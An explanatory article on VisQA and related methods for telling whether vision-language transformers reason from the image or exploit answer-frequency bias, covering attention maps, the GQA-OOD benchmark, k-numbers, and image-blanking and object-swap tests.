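# Using attention heads to tell reasoning from bias exploitation in vision-language transformers

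## What an attention head shows in a model that answers questions about images

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a free-form question about an image. Vision-language models, which take text and images as input, perform this task. Nearly all of them are transformers, neural networks in which units called attention heads set how much each item of the input draws from every other item. Vision-language models could help visually impaired people or let a robot navigate by verbal instruction. Researchers also use VQA to test reasoning, but a well-known weakness of the test is that a model can answer correctly without using the image.

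*VisQA* (Jaunet, Kervadec and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the weakness with the question "What is the color of the banana?" One model can find the banana in the photograph and answer with its colour. Another can have learned in training that the answer is nearly always "yellow", and output "yellow" whatever the photograph contains. If the banana is yellow, both models give the same answer and get the same score.

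Accuracy, the share of questions that a model gets right, does not separate reasoning from bias exploitation. *LXMERT* (Tan and Bansal, 2019) lists a baseline that receives the question but no image. It scores 41.1% on GQA, a dataset of about 1.7 million automatically generated questions about real photographs. The LXMERT model, which also receives the image, scores 60.3%, and humans score 89.3%. On GQA's binary questions, the baseline without an image scores 61.9%.

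Two models can also have similar accuracy while relying on the training statistics to different degrees. In *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?*, Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues (2020) trained two copies of a network, one on a version of GQA with smoothed answer frequencies and one on the raw, unbalanced version. Their overall accuracies were 60.7% and 59.8% respectively, but on questions whose correct answer is very rare for that kind of question, they scored 24.6% and 18.3%.

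Sorting questions by the rarity of their answers shows a tendency of the model as a whole, but not how the model arrived at one particular answer of "yellow". Jaunet and colleagues turned to individual questions because comparing trained models through statistics had not given them concrete answers about where the errors came from. They built VisQA, an interactive program that displays what every attention head does for one image and one question.

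### Reasoning and bias exploitation

Jaunet and colleagues define reasoning as "algebraically manipulating words and visual objects to answer a new question". The phrase adapts Bottou's definition in *From Machine Learning to Machine Reasoning* (2011), which has "previously acquired knowledge" in place of words and visual objects. Bottou's definition covers logical and probabilistic inference, as well as joining a character segmenter, a character recogniser and a language model into a system that reads a page of text. He wanted to show a continuity between such engineering and formal inference, not to separate reasoning from statistics. Kervadec and colleagues narrowed the definition to words and visual objects in 2020, and concluded that an answer drawn from dataset statistics is an "educated guess" rather than reasoning.

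Such guessing is called bias exploitation, where "bias" has a purely statistical meaning. A model picks up regularities or shortcuts from its training data, and these may lead it to give answers that were often correct in training instead of using the image. In the copy of the paper on Jaunet's website, Jaunet and colleagues describe this more narrowly as answering questions with "their most frequent answers". The broader description is better because a shortcut can also lead to an answer that is common but not the most frequent.

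Jaunet and colleagues then treat reasoning and bias exploitation as opposites, a working assumption that is not obviously true. A model might locate the banana, get only weak evidence of its colour from a dim photograph, and use the usual colour of bananas to decide. A person would do much the same, and few would call that a failure to reason. A wrong answer can also come from neither, as when the software that finds objects in the image has missed the banana. Kervadec and colleagues allowed for this in 2020 by keeping a third label, "other/unknown", for answers that fit neither description. In *How Transferable are Reasoning Patterns in VQA?*, a companion paper to VisQA, Kervadec, Jaunet and colleagues (2021) admit that they have no formal proof that their best model reasons, since nobody has ground truth on reasoning to check it against.

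### What one head computes

A transformer works on lists of vectors. It first splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector called its embedding. The model behind VisQA also adds two special tokens, CLS at the beginning and SEP, which only marks the end of the sentence. CLS doesn't represent a word, but during training the model learns to build its answer in the CLS vector.

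Each attention head holds three learned matrices. Multiplying a token's vector by them gives three new vectors, called the query, the key and the value. The query of the receiving token and the key of a possible source together settle how much passes between them, and the value of the source is what passes. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, write the whole operation as

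$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values of all tokens and $d_k$ is the length of one key. For a single receiving token $i$ this comes to

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})},\qquad \mathrm{output}_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,v_j$$

For each receiving token, the softmax takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of those exponentials, so the weights are positive and add up to 1. The table of all the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ is the head's attention map for that input, with one row for each receiving token and one column for each source.

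Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores from growing with $d_k$, the dimension of the query and key vectors. If the components of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$. Large scores push the softmax weights towards 0 or 1, where the gradients become so small that training stalls.

In self-attention, the case just described, the queries, keys and values all come from the same list. A cross-modal head, which passes information between words and image objects, differs only in computing queries from one modality and keys and values from the other. If the queries come from the words and the keys and values come from the objects, each word receives a mixture of objects.

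Working through one row by hand shows what the numbers mean. Suppose the word is "banana" and the picture contains a banana, a bowl and a table. The numbers are invented, and queries and keys have only four components to keep the arithmetic short, so $\sqrt{d_k}=2$.

- Query of the word "banana": (2, 0, 1, 1)
- Key of the banana object: (2, 1, 1, 1). The dot product is 6 and the scaled score 3.
- Key of the bowl: (1, 0, 0, 0). The dot product is 2 and the scaled score 1.
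- Key of the table: (0, 1, 0, 0). The dot product is 0 and the scaled score 0.

The exponentials of 3, 1 and 0 are 20.09, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 23.80. Dividing gives weights of 0.844 for the banana, 0.114 for the bowl and 0.042 for the table, and these sum to 1. The output for the word is then 0.844 times the value of the banana object, plus 0.114 times the value of the bowl, plus 0.042 times the value of the table. If the banana's value vector encodes green, most of that green reaches the word. (Without the division by 2, the weights would have been 0.980, 0.018 and 0.002.)

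The same row shows how a high weight can mislead. If the object detector misses the banana, the bowl and the table still score 1 and 0, but their two weights must now sum to 1. The bowl's weight rises to 0.731 and the table's to 0.269, although the bowl matches the word no better than before. A high weight means only that an object fits the query better than the other detected objects, which may fit poorly.

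If all three scores had been equal, each object would have received a third of the attention, and the word would have taken in a plain average of the objects. Real rows fall anywhere between an even split and all the attention on one object. Jaunet and colleagues use the k-number to summarise where a head falls in that range.

A transformer layer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, so one head can relate a noun to its object while another does something else. The layer joins their outputs end to end, multiplies the result by another learned matrix, and adds the product to its input vectors. A small feed-forward network then processes each vector separately. Items inside the transformer therefore exchange information only through attention, which matters for the argument about reasoning.

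### The VL-Transformer and its 136 attention maps

Jaunet and colleagues study the VL-Transformer, a small variant of Tan and Bansal's LXMERT (Learning Cross-Modality Encoder Representations from Transformers). After general pre-training on images and sentences, it is called tiny-LXMERT.

The model receives each image as a set of objects rather than as pixels. An object detector called Faster R-CNN proposes 36 objects per image, and each enters the transformer as 2,048 numbers describing its appearance plus four giving the position of its bounding box. The transformer first processes words and objects in separate streams, with nine language layers relating words to words and five vision layers relating objects to objects. The streams then exchange information in five cross-modal layers. In each of these, following Tan and Bansal's design, the words attend to the objects while the objects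 attend to the words, and then each stream goes through another round of self-attention.

At the end, a two-layer network takes the final vector of the CLS token and assigns a probability to each answer on a fixed list of the most frequent answers in the training set. The model outputs the most probable answer on this list, so it cannot give any other answer.

Each attention layer has four heads, so the nine language layers give 36 attention maps and the five vision layers give 20. Each of the five cross-modal layers has four kinds of attention with four heads each. That makes 16 maps per layer and 80 for the cross-modal layers, bringing the total to 136.

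| Name of head | What it updates | What it draws from | Layers | Heads in the VL-Transformer | Heads in LXMERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lang | words | words | 9 | 36 | 108 |
| vis | objects | objects | 5 | 20 | 60 |
| vl | words | objects | 5 | 20 | 60 |
| lv | objects | words | 5 | 20 | 60 |
| ll | words | words (inside cross-modal layers) | 5 | 20 | 60 |
| vv | objects | objects (inside cross-modal layers) | 5 | 20 | 60 |
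| Total | | | | 136 | 408 |

The last column follows from the size of the original model, LXMERT. It has the same arrangement of layers as the VL-Transformer, but 12 heads per layer instead of four and vectors of width 768 instead of 128. Kervadec and colleagues report 212 million parameters for LXMERT and 26 million for the VL-Transformer. Despite being about eight times larger, LXMERT scores less than three points higher on GQA, 59.6% against 56.8% for tiny-LXMERT. Jaunet and colleagues loaded the full LXMERT into VisQA and noted that it behaved similarly. That is some reason to take the small model as typical of its own family, though hardly of the much larger models that came later.

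In the table, "vl" means vision to language, the direction in which information travels. A vl head updates words from objects, so the words supply the queries, and the map has words as rows and objects as columns. An lv head does the opposite and has objects as rows. In their formulas, Kervadec and colleagues write L←V for vl and V←L for lv, with the arrow pointing at what the head updates. Tan and Bansal draw their arrow from the query to its sources, so their language-to-vision attention is what VisQA calls vl.

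The 2021 paper by Kervadec and colleagues also contains a notation error. The caption of the figure relating heads to question types gives V←L for both vl and lv. The notation table in the appendix correctly defines both, with vl as L←V. A reader who trusts the caption will mistake heads that bring visual information to the words for heads that do the reverse. The paper's text on colour questions makes a similar error, naming a V←L layer where the caption of the accompanying figure has L←V.

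The distinction matters because the answer comes from the language stream, where CLS sits among the words. Objects can influence words only through vl heads, so all visual evidence must pass through those 20 heads to reach the answer, either directly into CLS or into another word that CLS later attends to. An lv head can contribute only by changing an object that a vl head in a later layer attends to. If the VL-Transformer keeps Tan and Bansal's order of operations, the four lv heads and four vv heads of the last cross-modal layer cannot affect the answer, even if their attention maps look striking, because nothing uses the objects after them.

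The question "What is the color of the banana?" has ten tokens, counting the question mark and two special tokens. A vl map for it therefore holds 10 × 36 = 360 weights, and a map between objects holds 36 × 36 = 1,296. All 136 maps together hold 71,840 weights for this one short question, so any practical use of the method starts by choosing heads.

### Decoder models

Current vision-language models have mostly dropped this design. A decoder model cuts the image into a grid of patches, without an object detector, and feeds the resulting image tokens into a language model in one stream with the text. A grid of 24 by 24 patches gives 576 image tokens in place of 36 objects, and a patch need not correspond to a whole object such as a banana. A language model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 heads in place of 136. None is a dedicated vl or lv head, since any head can connect image and text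 tokens in any combination the mask allows. As Vaswani and colleagues describe for decoders in general, the mask stops each position from drawing on later ones. If the image comes first and the mask applies throughout, text tokens can therefore draw on the image, but not the reverse. In a vl head, the weights over the objects always sum to 1, even when the image contributes nothing useful. A decoder head spreads its weights over image and text together, so one can measure the share that goes to the image. Jaunet and colleagues held that VisQA would work on single-stream models, but not yet on models that take pixels directly, because these would produce too many visual tokens for its displays. Work on the newer models relies more on interventions than on heatmaps. For example, *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) reports that in five vision-language models a sparse set of heads carries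 the information that settles conflicts between the image and stored knowledge.

### The working hypothesis

VisQA rests on Jaunet and colleagues' explicit hypothesis that whether a transformer is reasoning or exploiting dataset bias can be seen in its trained parameters, particularly its attention maps. In the banana example, a model that reasons should have at least one vl head in which the row for "banana" or the row for CLS puts most of its weight on the banana object. If the model is only repeating the usual answer, those rows should be flat or concentrate on irrelevant objects.

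The architecture gives this hypothesis some support. Attention is the only channel between items, so an object's colour can reach the answer only through the weights in these maps. But the architecture doesn't guarantee that the hypothesis is true, because a weight sets the proportion in which a value enters the mixture, whatever that value contains. The banana object's value vector might encode its colour, or only that it is a banana. In the latter case, the head would link the word to the right object, and the model could still answer "yellow" because bananas usually are. Flat rows are ambiguous too, because a perfectly even row over 36 objects still passes on one thirty-sixth of the banana's value, and several heads in several layers can add such small amounts together.

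Attention maps can suggest how the model reached its answer, but testing that suggestion requires changing a head's weights, running the same question again and checking whether the answer changes.

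## Finding answers that may rest on dataset bias

VisQA comes with about 1,500 image-question pairs, each with 136 attention maps, so users need a way to choose which pairs to open. They also need a sign of bias exploitation that does not come from the attention maps, so that they can check whether they have read the maps correctly. Jaunet and colleagues use answer statistics for both purposes, because a model that relies on common answers should make mistakes when the correct answer is rare.

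### Sorting questions by how common their answers are

The idea comes from GQA-OOD, a benchmark that Kervadec and colleagues built from GQA in 2020. "OOD" stands for "out of distribution", which here means rare relative to the training data. They kept GQA's training set unchanged and selected validation and test questions in three steps.

The first step is to group the questions using GQA's annotations, which assign each question to a local group that combines a kind of question ("What color ...?") with a concept ("banana"). The validation set has 132,062 questions in 36,832 groups. An answer's rarity has to be measured within its group because red, for example, is common for roses but unusual for violets.

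In the second step, Kervadec and colleagues keep only the groups with uneven answers. They measure evenness by normalised entropy:

$$\bar e=-\frac{1}{\log d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}p_i\log p_i$$

Here $d$ is the number of possible answers in the group and $p_i$ is the share of answer $i$. The value is 1 if all answers are equally common and approaches 0 as one answer's share approaches 1. The filter keeps groups with a value below 0.9, a threshold that Kervadec and colleagues set empirically. In a group with two possible answers, the more common one must therefore be correct for more than about 68% of the questions. The filter leaves 51,045 validation questions in 3,849 groups and 2,796 test questions in 471 groups.

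The third step divides the answers within each group. An answer is rare if

$$|a_i|\le 1.2\,\mu(a)$$

where $|a_i|$ is the number of questions with that answer and $\mu(a)$ is the average number per answer in the group. All other answers are frequent. The papers call these two sets the "tail" and the "head" of the distribution, which has nothing to do with attention heads.

An invented group of 100 questions about the colour of bananas shows the effect.

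| Correct answer | Questions | Class in GQA-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| yellow | 70 | frequent |
| green | 15 | rare |
| brown | 8 | rare |
| white | 5 | rare |
| red | 2 | rare |

The normalised entropy is 0.60, so the group stays in. The average is 20 questions per answer and the cut-off is 24, which makes every answer except yellow rare. Because the cut-off is above the average, even an answer slightly more common than average counts as rare. About a third of the validation questions (17,163) have rare answers.

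### What the accuracy gap shows about a model

A model that always outputs "yellow" gets 70% of the banana questions right. Its accuracy is 100% on frequent answers and 0% on rare ones. Kervadec and colleagues express such differences as a relative gap:

$$\Delta=\frac{\text{accuracy on frequent answers}-\text{accuracy on rare answers}}{\text{accuracy on rare answers}}$$

They tested seven models on the GQA-OOD test questions. Two of them never receive the image. The "question prior" outputs the most probable answer for the question's group in the training set, and the LSTM is a small recurrent network that reads only the question. BUTD, BAN4 and MCAN use different forms of attention over detected objects. MMN combines an attention network of this kind with modules for separate reasoning steps.

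| Model | Receives the image | All (%) | Rare (%) | Frequent (%) | Gap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question prior | no | 21.6 | 17.8 | 24.1 | 35.4 |
| LSTM | no | 30.7 | 24.0 | 34.8 | 45.0 |
| BUTD | yes | 46.4 | 42.1 | 49.1 | 16.6 |
| BAN4 | yes | 50.2 | 47.2 | 51.9 | 9.9 |
| MCAN | yes | 50.8 | 46.5 | 53.4 | 14.8 |
| MMN | yes | 52.7 | 48.0 | 55.5 | 15.6 |
| LXMERT | yes | 54.6 | 49.8 | 57.7 | 15.9 |

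The two models without an image have by far the widest gaps, as expected if the gap reflects reliance on statistics. All five models that receive the image also do worse on rare answers. LXMERT has the best accuracy on rare answers, but its gap is hardly smaller than BUTD's and much wider than BAN4's, so a more accurate model does not necessarily depend less on how common the answer is.

Without the image, the LSTM still gets 24.0% of the rare answers right. A single correct rare answer is therefore some evidence that a model used the image, but not proof.

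Kervadec and colleagues also found that, on the validation questions, LXMERT gives a frequent answer where the correct answer is rare in 25% of cases. This rises to 42% when they lower the factor from 1.2 to 0.3, which leaves only the rarest answers. A version of the model with human-annotated objects shows almost no such rise. For the validation question "What is the man on?", about a man on a bridge, LXMERT answers correctly, while the other models that see the image output "bike" or "bicycle" and the LSTM outputs "skateboard".

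Kervadec and colleagues applied three bias-reduction methods to BUTD, and none helped. During training, RUBi adds a branch that receives only the question, to discourage the main network from learning what the question alone predicts. It drops the branch at test time. BP does something similar with answer statistics counted from the training set. LM refines BP by letting the network adjust how much weight those statistics get. Accuracy on rare answers fell from 42.1% to 35.7% with RUBi, 32.2% with LM and 30.8% with BP.

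The relative gap nevertheless shrank in all three cases, from 16.6% to 14.3%, 11.5% and 12.0%, because accuracy on frequent answers fell even faster than accuracy on rare ones. The gap therefore means little unless accuracy on rare answers is reported with it.

### Why VQA-CP was a poor guide

These methods were developed using VQA-CP, a 2018 benchmark that redistributes the questions of the VQA2 dataset so that answers are distributed differently in training and testing. If "yellow" dominates the training questions about bananas, another colour might dominate the test questions. LM raises BUTD's accuracy on VQA-CP from 40.1% to 52.0%, but lowers it by about ten points on the rare answers of GQA-OOD.

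A model can score higher on VQA-CP without getting better at finding the relevant object in the image, because it only has to avoid answers that were common in training. Kervadec and colleagues recount three criticisms by Teney and colleagues (2020). First, researchers used their knowledge of how the test set was built, for example, that its answer frequencies were the inverse of those in training. Second, they usually tuned their settings on the test questions, because the benchmark has no validation set. Third, they could not test a model under ordinary conditions without retraining it on other data. Jaunet and colleagues add that even random predictions can improve the score.

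Some methods train a model to attend to the image regions that people consider relevant, and these methods did very well on VQA-CP. But Shrestha and colleagues (2020), also cited by Kervadec and colleagues, found that training a model to attend to random regions worked at least as well. A higher score after a change in attention therefore doesn't show that the model now attends to the right object.

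GQA-OOD avoids much of this problem. It keeps the ordinary training set, has a validation set with its own rare answers, and lets researchers test the same trained model on both rare and frequent answers. Its weakness is that GQA's questions are generated automatically, with synthetic syntax and a limited vocabulary, so results may not carry over to questions that people would ask.

### Judging one answer by its rarity

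In 2020 Kervadec and colleagues also proposed labels for individual answers. They label an answer as reasoning if it is correct and rare, as bias if it is wrong and frequent while the correct answer is rare, and as "other/unknown" otherwise. For these labels they use a stricter definition of rare, below 0.7 times the group average, and treat answers between 0.7 and 1.2 times the average as borderline.

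By these labels, 11.6% of LXMERT's answers on the validation questions count as reasoning. The "reasoning" label appears mostly on questions that ask the model to verify something, choose between two things or apply a logical operator, and the "bias" label mostly on open questions. Luck may partly explain this pattern, because the first three kinds of question have only two possible answers, so a random guess would often produce a correct rare answer and be labeled "reasoning".

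Jaunet and colleagues use a different criterion in VisQA. They presume bias when a wrong answer is among the 20% most frequent for its kind of question and the true answer is among the 20% least frequent. In the banana group, which has five possible answers, this means the model outputs "yellow" for a red banana. The third column below can be filled in only because the cases are invented.

| True colour | Model's answer | How the answer came about | VisQA's rule | GQA-OOD labels |
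|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | yellow | The model ignored the image | bias | bias |
| brown | yellow | The model ignored the image | no verdict | bias |
| yellow | yellow | The model ignored the image | no verdict | other/unknown |
| yellow | yellow | The model found the banana and used its colour | no verdict | other/unknown |
| red | green | The model misjudged the colour in a dim photograph | no verdict | other/unknown |
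| red | yellow | The object detector missed the banana | bias | bias |
| red | red | The model took the colour from a red bowl nearby | no verdict | reasoning |

The third and fourth rows are the main difficulty because no rule based on frequencies can separate them. The problem also affects many answers. If a model outputs "yellow" for all 100 bananas, all 100 answers come from bias. VisQA's rule flags the two wrong answers about red bananas and the GQA-OOD labels flag 15, but neither flags any of the 70 correct answers.

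Jaunet and colleagues note that questions with frequent answers are harder to analyse because a model that exploits bias will answer them correctly. VisQA therefore ranks images by the ratio of questions with rare answers to questions with frequent answers, highest first. The ranking depends only on the dataset, so it surfaces images on which bias would be visible, whether or not the loaded model is biased.

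Some errors do not fit the rule. When asked "What is the woman holding?" about a woman with a hair dryer, the model answers "remote-control", which is not among the ten most common answers to that question. When asked "Is the knife in the top part of the photo?", a model answers "yes" with more than 95% confidence. The knife is at the bottom, and "yes" is correct for only 33% of similar questions, so giving the most common answer, "no", would have been correct.

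The rule is also vague for yes/no questions, since 20% of two answers is less than one answer. Jaunet and colleagues still class "yes" as a rare answer to "Is the person wearing shorts?", so they must apply the rule more loosely there.

### Are rare answers about objects that are harder to detect?

In both the knife case and the hair dryer case, the object detector missed the object in question. If detectors miss more of the objects behind rare answers, low accuracy on those answers could be due to poor detection rather than bias. To check this, Kervadec and colleagues (2021) measured the detector's recall, the share of the objects needed for the answer that it finds. Recall was 89.7% for questions with frequent answers and 89.0% for those with rare answers.

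Those figures use a loose standard, counting a detected box if its overlap with the true box is at least 0.2 of the area the two boxes cover together. At a threshold of 0.5, recall was 77.1% for frequent answers and 75.8% for rare ones. At 0.8, it was 12.7% and 12.6%. The differences between frequent and rare answers are too small to explain the accuracy gap.

The check is convincing for the dataset as a whole, but it can't rule out a detector error in an individual case. Even by the loosest standard, the detector misses about one in ten of the objects needed to answer a question. Recall by overlap also measures only whether a box is in the right place, and the vector for that box may still fail to encode that the banana is red. Before attributing a flagged answer to bias, a user should look at the detected boxes, which VisQA can draw on the image.

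### Asking a second question about the same image

A follow-up question can expose a correct answer's reliance on dataset bias when answer frequencies alone cannot. Jaunet and colleagues give the example of a GQA question, "Is this a mirror or a sofa?", which the model correctly answered with "mirror". When they then asked their own question, "Is there a mirror in this image?", the model answered "no". In GQA, "mirror" is the correct answer to the first question in 85% of cases, so they suspect that the model relied on this regularity.

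A correct "mirror" is weak evidence that the model used the image. Suppose a model that uses the image gets this question right 95% of the time. A model that always outputs "mirror" gets it right 85% of the time, so a correct "mirror" raises the odds that the model used the image by a factor of only 0.95/0.85, or about 1.12. A correct "sofa" would be much stronger evidence, because a model that always outputs "mirror" can never produce it.

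The second answer contradicts the first, so the model cannot have reliably recognised a mirror and used that in both answers. But the contradiction doesn't show which answer came from bias. If "no" is the usual answer in the dataset to questions like the second, bias may have produced the "no". The second question also requires more evidence than the first. A vague impression of something flat and shiny is enough for the model to prefer "mirror" over "sofa", but may be too weak for it to confirm that a mirror is there.

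A better test would repeat the original question on photographs of sofas. If the model outputs "mirror" for those too, bias becomes much more likely. If it switches to "sofa", it must be using something in the image.

### Blanking the image

Researchers now more often keep the question and change the image. This method doesn't need a table of answer frequencies, and it works on decoder models, whose training data are usually too large and varied for such a table. They can also apply it to correct answers.

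In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) replaced the image with a black frame of the same size. They ran nine openly available vision-language models on the same 1,000 questions and put each of the 9,000 model-question pairs through up to three checks.

The first check tests whether the model detects that the image is missing. Hong and Quan measure how much the model's probability for statements such as "The image is completely black" rises when the frame is black. The average log-probability per token has to rise by more than 1.5. A rise of 1.5 makes each token about 4.5 times as likely on average.

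The second check is whether the model's output depends on the image. They compare the probabilities of the next token with the real image and with the black one, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

$$D_{KL}\big(P(\cdot\mid \text{image},Q)\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid \text{black frame},Q)\big)=\sum_t P(t\mid \text{image},Q)\,\log\frac{P(t\mid \text{image},Q)}{P(t\mid \text{black frame},Q)}$$

Here $Q$ is the question and $t$ runs over the possible next tokens. The value is 0 if the image makes no difference. Hong and Quan average it over the 30% of positions in the response where it is largest, and require the average to exceed 1.0. The last check is whether the model answers the question about the black frame or declines to.

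| Response mode | Registers the missing image | Output depends on the image | Response to the black frame | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual blindness | no | not considered | not considered | 5.6% |
| Language shortcut | yes | no | not considered | 18.6% |
| Visual sycophancy | yes | yes | gives an answer | 28.1% |
| Robust refusal | yes | yes | declines | 47.8% |

Of the four modes, language shortcut is the closest to bias exploitation. Accuracy would not have revealed it, because with the real image the models answered 69.4% of the language-shortcut questions correctly, against 71.3% of all questions. The mode's share of pairs ranges from 39.8% for Phi-3.5-Vision to 0.9% for Qwen3-VL-32B. These differences are more informative than the overall share of 18.6%, because Hong and Quan placed the cut-off of 1.0 near the lowest quarter of all scores, and a different cut-off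 would move many pairs between language shortcut and the two modes below it in the table.

"Visual sycophancy" means that the model registers the black frame and still makes up an answer. Despite the name, it involves no pressure from a user. An earlier version of the paper put its share at 75.9% because the test counted 4,299 refusals as made-up answers. The corrected share is 28.1%, but even this does not measure bias exploitation on real images. The output in these pairs did depend on the image, and the label only describes what the model does when a black frame replaces it.

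The labels are also unreliable for single answers. Two people who did not know the labels compared the models' responses to the real and black images for 150 pairs. They judged that the final answer had changed or disappeared in 48.8% of the pairs labelled as language shortcuts. An answer that changes when the image is black is unlikely to have come from the question alone, so the user should compare the two answers directly as well as read the score.

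If the model outputs "yellow" for both the banana photograph and the black frame, it did not need the photograph to produce that answer. But it may still have used the photograph when it had one, by finding a yellow banana in it, and fallen back on the usual colour of bananas only when it was given the black frame.

A change of answer can also be misleading. If the model declines to answer about a black frame, it has detected that the frame is black, which is much easier than finding a banana.

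### Removing only the object

In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) first removed the whole image and then only the object in question. Their main benchmark is POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if a given object is in the image. Seven models scored between 50% and 57% on POPE without any image, compared with 94% to 98% normally. This shows that the models need an image for this test, but not that they need to see the object itself.

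Lan and colleagues took questions whose correct answer was "yes" and blacked out the object along its outline. The models had said "yes" to between 93% and 99% of these questions, and with the object hidden they still did for 67% to 94%. Blacking out the whole rectangle around the object, which also hides its silhouette and some of its surroundings, lowered this to between 44% and 84%.

In the strictest version, an image generator replaced the object with an unrelated one, so that "no" became the correct answer. Six models still answered "yes" in 27% (Qwen3-VL-4B) to 63% (LLaVA-1.5-7B) of cases. If a model reports a baseball glove after the glove has been replaced, the rest of the scene was enough for its answer. The model still uses the image, because it must recognize the baseball field to infer that a glove is likely, so testing it with a black frame would not reveal this fault.

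The entity swap gives the most specific evidence about a single answer. If the answer changes from "yes" to "no", something about the replaced object mattered, provided that the generator changed nothing else in the picture. If the answer stays "yes", the object was not necessary for it but may still have contributed. Lan and colleagues therefore also measured the decision margin, $\log p(\text{yes})-\log p(\text{no})$, and found that it fell after the swap. If the margin drops from 4 to 1, for example, the model still answers "yes", but it was using the object to some extent.

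The form of the question also affects these tests. Hong and Quan found that Qwen3-VL-32B declined to answer about a black frame in 98.0% of pairs. When Lan and colleagues removed the image and offered the same model "unknown" as a third option beside "yes" and "no", the model never chose "unknown". The two set-ups differ in more than the options, but a definite "yes" or "no" without an image does not prove that the model failed to detect that the image was missing.

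Scores without an image should also be compared with the best score a model could get by giving the same answer every time, rather than with chance. For example, in a multiple-choice test where the model has to match a three-dimensional block figure to one of five drawings, chance is 20%. But if the correct drawing always comes third, a model that always picks the third option scores 100% without an image, having learned nothing about block figures. For any single question, the user can shuffle the options and see whether the model picks the same drawing or still picks the third option.

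For the question about the banana's colour, the most direct test is a picture in which only that colour has changed. None of the earlier changes quite fits, because the question has no correct answer without the image or the banana.

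## Scoring heads and choosing which to inspect

After picking a suspect answer, a user decides which of its 136 attention maps to open. VisQA guides this choice with the k-number, which measures how concentrated a head's attention is. Other studies score heads by where their attention goes, how much they contribute to the answer, or what kind of task their output reveals. A user can end up inspecting quite different heads depending on which score they use.

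### The k-number

The measure comes from Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*. They showed that attention works like retrieval from an associative memory called a modern Hopfield network. If one stored pattern matches the query much better than the others, the memory returns that pattern. If a few similar patterns stand out, it returns an average of those few, and if none stands out, it returns an average of them all. To estimate how many patterns a head averages over, they found the smallest number of its attention weights that add up to 0.90.

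For row $i$ of an attention map, with the weights sorted from largest to smallest as $\alpha_{i(1)}\ge\alpha_{i(2)}\ge\dots$, this is

$$k_i=\min\Big\{m:\ \sum_{r=1}^{m}\alpha_{i(r)}\ge 0.90\Big\}$$

Jaunet and colleagues normalise this count by the number of items in the row. Suppose the row for "banana" covers 36 objects and its three largest weights are 0.70, 0.15 and 0.06. The first two add up to 0.85 and all three to 0.91, so three objects are enough and k is 3/36, or 8%. In a uniform row, each object has a weight of 1/36, so 32 objects reach only 0.889. The row needs 33, and k is 92%. The k-number therefore increases as attention goes from peaked to uniform.

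VisQA draws each head as a rectangle and colours it by one of four bands, with upper limits of 12, 25, 50 and 99. Jaunet and colleagues took the idea of uneven bands from Ramsauer and colleagues but used different limits.

| VisQA's band | Objects needed, out of 36 | Equivalent by the 2020 limits |
|---|---|---|
| under 12% | 1 to 4 | small (1 object) or medium (2 to 4) |
| 12% to under 25% | 5 to 8 | large |
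| 25% to under 50% | 9 to 17 | large |
| 50% to under 99% | 18 to 33 | very large (large for exactly 18) |

Jaunet and colleagues want users to examine VisQA's lowest band first. In that band, a head with 90% of its attention on one object has the same colour as a head that divides its attention among four.

The count is also sensitive to small weights. Suppose a word's row puts 60% of its attention on the banana and spreads the other 40% evenly over the remaining 35 objects. The row needs 28 objects to reach 90%, so its k-number is 78%, which falls in the band for the least selective heads. A user who opens only heads with low k-numbers would miss this focus on the banana.

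Short questions cause a different problem in heads that attend to words. "Is the train blue?" has seven tokens. If VisQA divides by seven, even a row with all its attention on one word has a k-number of 14%, so these heads can't reach the lowest band.

### From rows to a head

Each row has its own k-number, so VisQA combines a head's k-numbers into one value. The user can choose the minimum, the median or the maximum. Three invented vl heads show how much this choice matters for the ten-token question about the banana's colour.

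| Head | k-numbers of its ten rows | Minimum | Median | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "banana" needs 1 object, the other nine rows need 33 | 3% | 92% | 92% |
| B | every row needs 7 objects | 19% | 19% | 19% |
| C | seven rows need 3 objects, three rows need 33 | 8% | 8% | 92% |

Head A ranks first by the minimum, head C by the median and head B by the maximum. Head A may matter most here because it picks out a single object for the word "banana", but the median doesn't show this because it stays high unless about half of the rows are peaked. Jaunet and colleagues offer the choice of statistic for this reason. The minimum, however, is too sensitive, since one peaked row is enough to lower it, even if that row belongs to the question mark.

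### Peaked, uniform and "bimorph" heads

A head's k-number for one question is easier to interpret when compared with the head's usual values. For any selected head, VisQA plots the distribution of k-numbers over its roughly 1,500 validation pairs and marks the current pair with a red bar. Two more charts group the k-numbers by the operations the questions require.

Kervadec and colleagues (2021) describe three shapes of attention. Some heads are peaked for nearly every input, some are uniform for nearly every input, and "bimorph" heads are peaked for some inputs and uniform for others. Bimorph heads appeared mostly in the oracle model, which receives human-annotated objects, and the shape of some heads varied with the question function. Taking a single median over the dataset hides bimorph heads. For example, a head that is peaked for 55% of questions and uniform for 45% would look like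 an ordinary peaked head.

Jaunet and colleagues suggest that a head with a constantly high k-number may be useless, because a plain average could replace it. They read a constantly low k-number as a sign that the head conveys key information. The first reading is easier to defend, because a head could also have a constantly low k-number by putting all its attention on the SEP token, which would give the user no information about the banana.

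The distribution helps identify unusual behaviour. If a head is normally peaked for colour questions but uniform for the current one, the user has a reason to inspect it. Of the six deep-learning experts who tried VisQA, four called these statistics its least useful feature, and one explained that they were "useful in theory, but less usable in practice". The other two used them to check whether a head was behaving outside its normal range.

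In Kervadec and colleagues' paper, the caption of the figure that introduces the three shapes mistakenly gives peaked heads a high median k and uniform heads a low one. The body of the paper has it right. The VisQA paper seems to swap its examples too. Its text cites a map that links "knife" to many objects as peaked, and a map that links "knife" only to the knife as uniform.

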